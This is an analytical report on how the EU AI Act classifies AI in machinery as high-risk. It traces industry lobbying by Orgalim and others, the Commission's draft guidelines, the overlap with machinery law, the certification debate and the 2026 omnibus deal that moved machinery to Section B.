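One of the Commission's examples is AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. An independent shut-off valve might change that classification, although the Commission does not discuss one.

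Other examples involve products like those Orgalim's members make. AI that times the closing of lift doors may be a safety component even if the provider only wants the lift to run efficiently. AI that directs a crop sprayer may also be one, because it could spray chemicals near people. AI that a farm robot uses to forecast yields is normally not a safety component, because a wrong forecast wouldn't injure anyone.

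The European Commission judges a system's intended purpose from its instructions, sales material and technical documentation together, so providers are not completely free to choose a convenient one. If these materials present a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them when the advertising suggests otherwise.

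The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argued in its July statement, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that this approach blurs the line between a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, which the AI Act defines separately. It also asked for criteria for when predictive maintenance stops being operational support and becomes a safety function.

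Several of DIHK's requests resemble Orgalim's from 2022. DIHK wants the Commission to generally leave decision support and predictive maintenance out of the high-risk class, as long as they remain under "meaningful human oversight". This is more defensible than Orgalim's version, which any human intervention would have satisfied, because the oversight has to be meaningful. For critical infrastructure, where the use-case route also depends on the term "safety component", DIHK wants the failure test to account for redundancy, fallback mechanisms and independent safety layers. This is more careful than Orgalim's "only", because the other safeguards would count as evidence about the danger but would not automatically exempt the AI. DIHK also accepts that collision-avoidance systems in machinery may be high-risk, which would cover the forklift.

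DIHK also objects to the draft's approach to Annex III, which it says treats several connected AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It considers "material influence" too vague and fears that one component that profiles people could make every connected system high-risk.

Electricity companies had asked for something similar a year earlier. In its reply to the Commission's 2025 consultation, Eurelectric (2025) asked to limit the high-risk class to AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, leaving out "supportive or peripheral algorithms". In Social Europe, ETUC raises the opposite concern, that narrowing "safety component" any further could remove systems such as the forklift brake from the high-risk class. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for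 Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application.

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. The Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article by the compliance software seller Secure Privacy. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Orgalim does not seem to have published a reply to either the 2025 or the 2026 consultation, so it is unclear whether it still wants its two filters in their original form.

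## Whether the AI Act should apply to machinery directly

Orgalim's filters would have taken individual AI systems out of the high-risk class. Orgalim also argued more generally that machinery should be left to machinery law, because that law already covers the dangers of AI in machines and a second set of requirements would duplicate it. Lawmakers rejected this argument in 2024 and partly accepted it in 2026.

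### The duplication argument

Orgalim made its most detailed case in February 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In its comments on the Machinery Directive, Orgalim explained how each essential requirement applies to a machine with AI. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse. Faults in the control system's hardware or software must not lead to hazardous situations. The machine must not start while someone is in the danger zone. These rules apply whatever technology the manufacturer uses, and Orgalim concluded that the directive had no legal gaps and needed no revision.

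This is partly convincing for the robot cell. If the camera system fails to detect a worker and the robot keeps moving, the manufacturer has not met the directive's requirements, whether the cause is a loose cable or a badly trained network.

Orgalim's assurances about the technology are less convincing. It wrote that the learning phase ends before a machine goes into service, but also that manufacturers may let a machine use new patterns during operation. It reported that its members had sold machines with AI for many years without harming users' safety, but gave no accident figures.

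In 2022 Orgalim used the argument against the AI Act, claiming that product laws, particularly the Machinery Directive, already dealt with the risks addressed by Articles 9 to 15, the Act's main technical requirements. In its summary, Orgalim called for "exempting already regulated areas", but none of its amendments would have exempted machinery. One would have required human oversight only where the risk analysis under product law showed a need for it. Another would have deleted the Act's own concept of "substantial modification", a change to a product that requires a new conformity assessment. Orgalim also wanted to remove the Commission's power to write "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

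Eleven other industry associations, including those for home appliances, machine tools and medical technology, joined Orgalim in a statement, *Industry calls on EU legislators to respect principles*, which Orgalim published on 30 September 2022. They too warned of duplicated and conflicting requirements, but were more flexible than Orgalim had been in March. They could accept common specifications as a temporary fallback, and they wanted each sector's law to define substantial modification. They also asked that manufacturers be able to build the AI Act's risk and quality management into their existing systems, which the 2024 Act allows.

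### Where the two laws overlap

EU lawmakers responded to the duplication claim in recital 37 of the 2026 amendment. They argued that the AI Act adds to product law "without duplicating" it because it deals with risks inherent to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Slides from a 2022 conference of the occupational safety network EUROSHNET similarly state that machinery law was technology-neutral but had no explicit requirements for AI, so lawmakers needed to adapt it.

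The camera system in the robot cell shows how far each side is right.

| Problem with the camera system | Machinery Directive of 2006 | AI Act's high-risk requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The software crashes | A software fault must not create a hazard | The system must be robust |
| An attacker changes its settings | The control system must withstand external influences, which in Orgalim's view include attacks | The system must resist attacks |
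| The training images include nobody in a wheelchair | A general duty to assess risks, but no rule on data | Training data must be relevant and representative |
| Nobody can tell why it missed a worker | No specific rule on AI logs | The system must record events |

In the first two rows, the laws have much the same requirements. In the last two, the directive forbids the dangerous result but gives the manufacturer and the inspector little help in preventing or explaining it. Bias is a safety hazard when a machine's camera recognises some people less reliably than others.

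The overlap grew when lawmakers replaced the directive with the Machinery Regulation. The regulation specifically addresses software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. In *Machinery Regulation* (2021), its response to the Commission's proposal, Orgalim had objected that new requirements for digital technologies would threaten the law's technological neutrality. Its complaint about double regulation became stronger partly because lawmakers did not accept that objection.

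Lawmakers were not entirely consistent either. They denied duplication in recital 37 but accepted in recital 42 that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps". Perhaps they meant that the requirements differ but the paperwork overlaps. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's procedures with those of product law.

### Does independent certification make machines safer?

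Under the Machinery Directive, manufacturers of machines on a high-risk list could assess their own products if harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements. In April 2021 the Commission proposed requiring a notified body to assess every machine on the list. The change would also have enlarged the AI Act's high-risk class.

Industry answered in a joint statement that there was "no evidence" that third-party certified machines are any safer. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the association of Europe's digital industries, published the statement on 4 October, and Agence Europe's *‘machinery’ directive, industry publishes priorities for future regulation* (2021) lists Orgalim among the 17 signatories. A week later, in *Machinery Proposal* (2021), Orgalim added that no data showed more accidents or lower legal compliance among self-certified machines. It noted that authorities had also found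 some third-party certified machines non-compliant, and that notified bodies vary in competence and often struggle with new technologies such as AI.

Orgalim also disputed the Commission's estimate that certification adds only 1 per cent to a machine's price. It put the cost at €10,000 to €40,000 in some sectors, and at 5 to 40 per cent of the value of equipment built to order, such as customised switchboards. Certification could delay a product by 10 to 15 weeks or more, which matters for seasonal machinery.

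The trade unions disagreed. ETUC (2022) pointed to the Commission's impact assessment and to checks by national authorities, which had found manufacturers applying standards wrongly, testing incompletely or deliberately breaking the rules. It also mentioned reports of accidents with AI-operated machines that did not comply with the directive. But it gave no numbers, and such cases do not show how often a notified body would have caught the problem.

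The testing industry's trade association, whose members earn money from certification, had laboratories test 120 household products that manufacturers or importers had declared safe themselves. The testing company Intertek reports in *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) that 85 did not comply, and 28 of those could have injured people or damaged property. This is a poor result for self-declaration, but the study had no certified products for comparison. Results for products such as hairdryers and heaters also may not apply to industrial machinery, whose buyers may check suppliers more carefully than consumers do.

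Orgalim was therefore probably right that good comparative data were missing. But it answered its own question, whether certified machines are safer, with "No", and missing data cannot support that answer. A simple comparison of accident rates could also mislead, since manufacturers who choose a notified body may build more difficult machines or already be more careful. Neither side offered a comparison of accident records from before and after the directive's 2006 revision, which might help because, according to ETUC, third-party assessment was compulsory for listed machines until then.

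### Which AI needs a notified body under machinery law

Some governments shared Orgalim's concern. In March 2022, Sweden asked to keep the directive's more limited use of third-party assessment, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Machinery Regulation* (2022). Lawmakers then compromised by dividing the high-risk list, Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, into two parts. A notified body must always assess products in Part A. Manufacturers can still assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications.

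Under Article 6 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a category belongs in Part A if it presents a "serious inherent potential risk" and meets at least one further condition:

- no harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant safety requirements;
- similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the manufacturer's safety measures;
- manufacturers repeatedly misapply the standards, and inspections have not solved the problem;
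- methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are still uncertain.

A category with the same level of risk that meets none of these conditions goes into Part B. Part A has only six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. Four cover conventional products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two concern AI. One covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machinery with such systems built in, but only with respect to those systems, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

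Orgalim's members thus kept self-assessment for most machines but lost it for some of their AI. How much they lost depends on how "self-evolving" is interpreted. The camera system's weights no longer change, so on a narrow reading it is not self-evolving and does not belong in Part A. Intertek (2025) reads the term more broadly, arguing that training is itself a form of evolution whose effects appear when the system operates, so most machine-learning components will probably be covered.

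Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, and the wording gives some reason to doubt it. If every trained system were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". But a network that no longer learns after training is still hard to test, which is one reason to want an independent check.

How much machinery AI is high-risk under the AI Act depends largely on how the list of machinery needing third-party assessment is read. On Intertek's reading, almost every trained safety component in a machine meets the third-party condition. On the narrow reading, a frozen system, which no longer learns, meets it only if the component or the machine is listed for some other reason. The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B once its risks no longer meet any of the four conditions, for instance because good standards exist.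 Manufacturers could then assess those products themselves, but the AI might still be high-risk because self-assessment depends on applying standards.

### How lawmakers reopened the question

The Council general approach, the Parliament position and the 2024 Act all kept machinery in Section A, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. When Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, Orgalim's response, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), supported the law's aims and did not ask lawmakers to move machinery out of Section A. It warned that compliance would be demanding for smaller manufacturers and asked for timely standards, clear guidelines and uniform interpretation.

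The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in its omnibus of 19 November 2025. Nine days later, Orgalim's adviser Guerzoni (2025) called the changes positive but marginal in *EU Digital Package Falls Short for EU’s Tech Manufacturers*. In January, Orgalim added in *Data & AI Omnibuses* (2026) that some of the proposals could create more uncertainty, and referred lawmakers to its separate simplification recommendations.

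The demand became specific on 12 March 2026, when Orgalim and nearly 50 other associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which called for moving sectors with their own product safety laws from Section A to Section B. In its negotiating position on 25 March, Parliament likewise proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B.

In a note of 17 April, the Council of the European Union recorded "no support" among governments for such a radical change, which it said would largely exempt the sectors from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future" and fragment the law. It offered other concessions instead, including a narrower definition of "safety component" and a way to switch off AI Act requirements where product law already had similar ones. But it also asked governments whether they could go further if Parliament was not satisfied. One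 option was to move some laws, with the Machinery Regulation as the example, and the eventual compromise took this form.

Talks collapsed over this issue on 28 April, according to *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) by the British technology association techUK. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May (Caroli, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, 2026). It moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices and radio equipment in Section A.

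It is hard to say how much Orgalim contributed to this outcome. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) credits intensive lobbying by Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML, and reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally pushed for the exemption. A wiki is weak evidence for what happened in private negotiations, but pressure from a large member state would help explain why machinery was exempted and medical devices were not.

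### The €600,000 estimate

The March letter cited two estimates of what a high-risk AI system could cost a small or medium-sized firm. The first, from the Commission's original impact assessment, was up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The second, €600,000 in initial costs, is based on a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. It includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for external certification, and 10 to 20 per cent of management time.

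The letter puts the resulting loss at 30 to 40 per cent of profit. If that means the full €600,000 as a share of one year's profit, the firm's annual profit is €1.5 million to €2 million, and a less profitable firm would lose a larger share.

After the deal, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claimed that moving machinery would save a typical small firm up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. This claim goes well beyond what the underlying estimate supports, because the estimate covers the whole cost of complying with the AI Act, not just the part that repeats machinery law. A manufacturer will still need staff, tests and documents to meet equivalent requirements under machinery law, and a notified body for anything in Part A. The estimate's certification cost is also at least five times the top of Orgalim's 2021 range for machinery, although the two figures may cover different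 work.

DIGITALEUROPE also said that manufacturers would no longer face "double conformity assessment". This saving, too, may be smaller than it sounds, because even for products that remain in Section A, Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the product's own assessment. EUROGIP does see a benefit for a manufacturer that would otherwise have assessed an AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under the other.

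### What the move changes

The Commission must now add requirements for AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists essential health and safety requirements. The new requirements must be equivalent to the AI Act's and cover AI in machines that Article 6(1) of that Act classifies as high-risk. The Commission will add them through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

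The amendment requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, so the Commission can adapt the wording to machines but has little room to drop whole subjects. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, including a duty on employers to inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. The AI Act no longer imposes this duty for AI in machinery that is high-risk only by the product route. Orgalim argued in 2022 that the directive on work equipment already governs machines in use, but that directive dates from 2009 and was not written with AI in mind.

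The other two changes matter more to Orgalim's members outside machinery. Article 6(1c), which disregards third-party assessments unrelated to health and safety, mainly helps makers of radio equipment. The clarified Article 43(3) covers only Section A products, so machine builders' choice of procedure depends on the Machinery Regulation, which still requires a notified body for machinery in Part A. Orgalim therefore prevailed on which law should contain the AI requirements, but not on certification.

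ETUC's 2022 objections still apply to any weakening of the rules. It called third-party assessment an extra layer of protection and wanted all AI technologies in machinery classified as high-risk, including those without a safety function. In 2026 it again warned against simplifying the rules at the expense of workers' safety. Industry replies that machinery law already protects workers and that a second layer mainly delays useful products. But ETUC had also welcomed more specific safety requirements for AI within machinery law, so moving the requirements there need not be a defeat for the unions if the Commission carries them over in full.

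Orgalim will get the kind of technology-specific requirements in machinery law that it opposed in 2021. It does not appear to have published a reaction to the deal, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the new machinery rules by early December 2026. EUROGIP says lawmakers aimed to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and expects the practical effect to depend on the content of the delegated acts. If the Commission misses the 2028 deadline, high-risk AI in machinery will be subject only to the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, which is roughly what Orgalim asked for in 2022.
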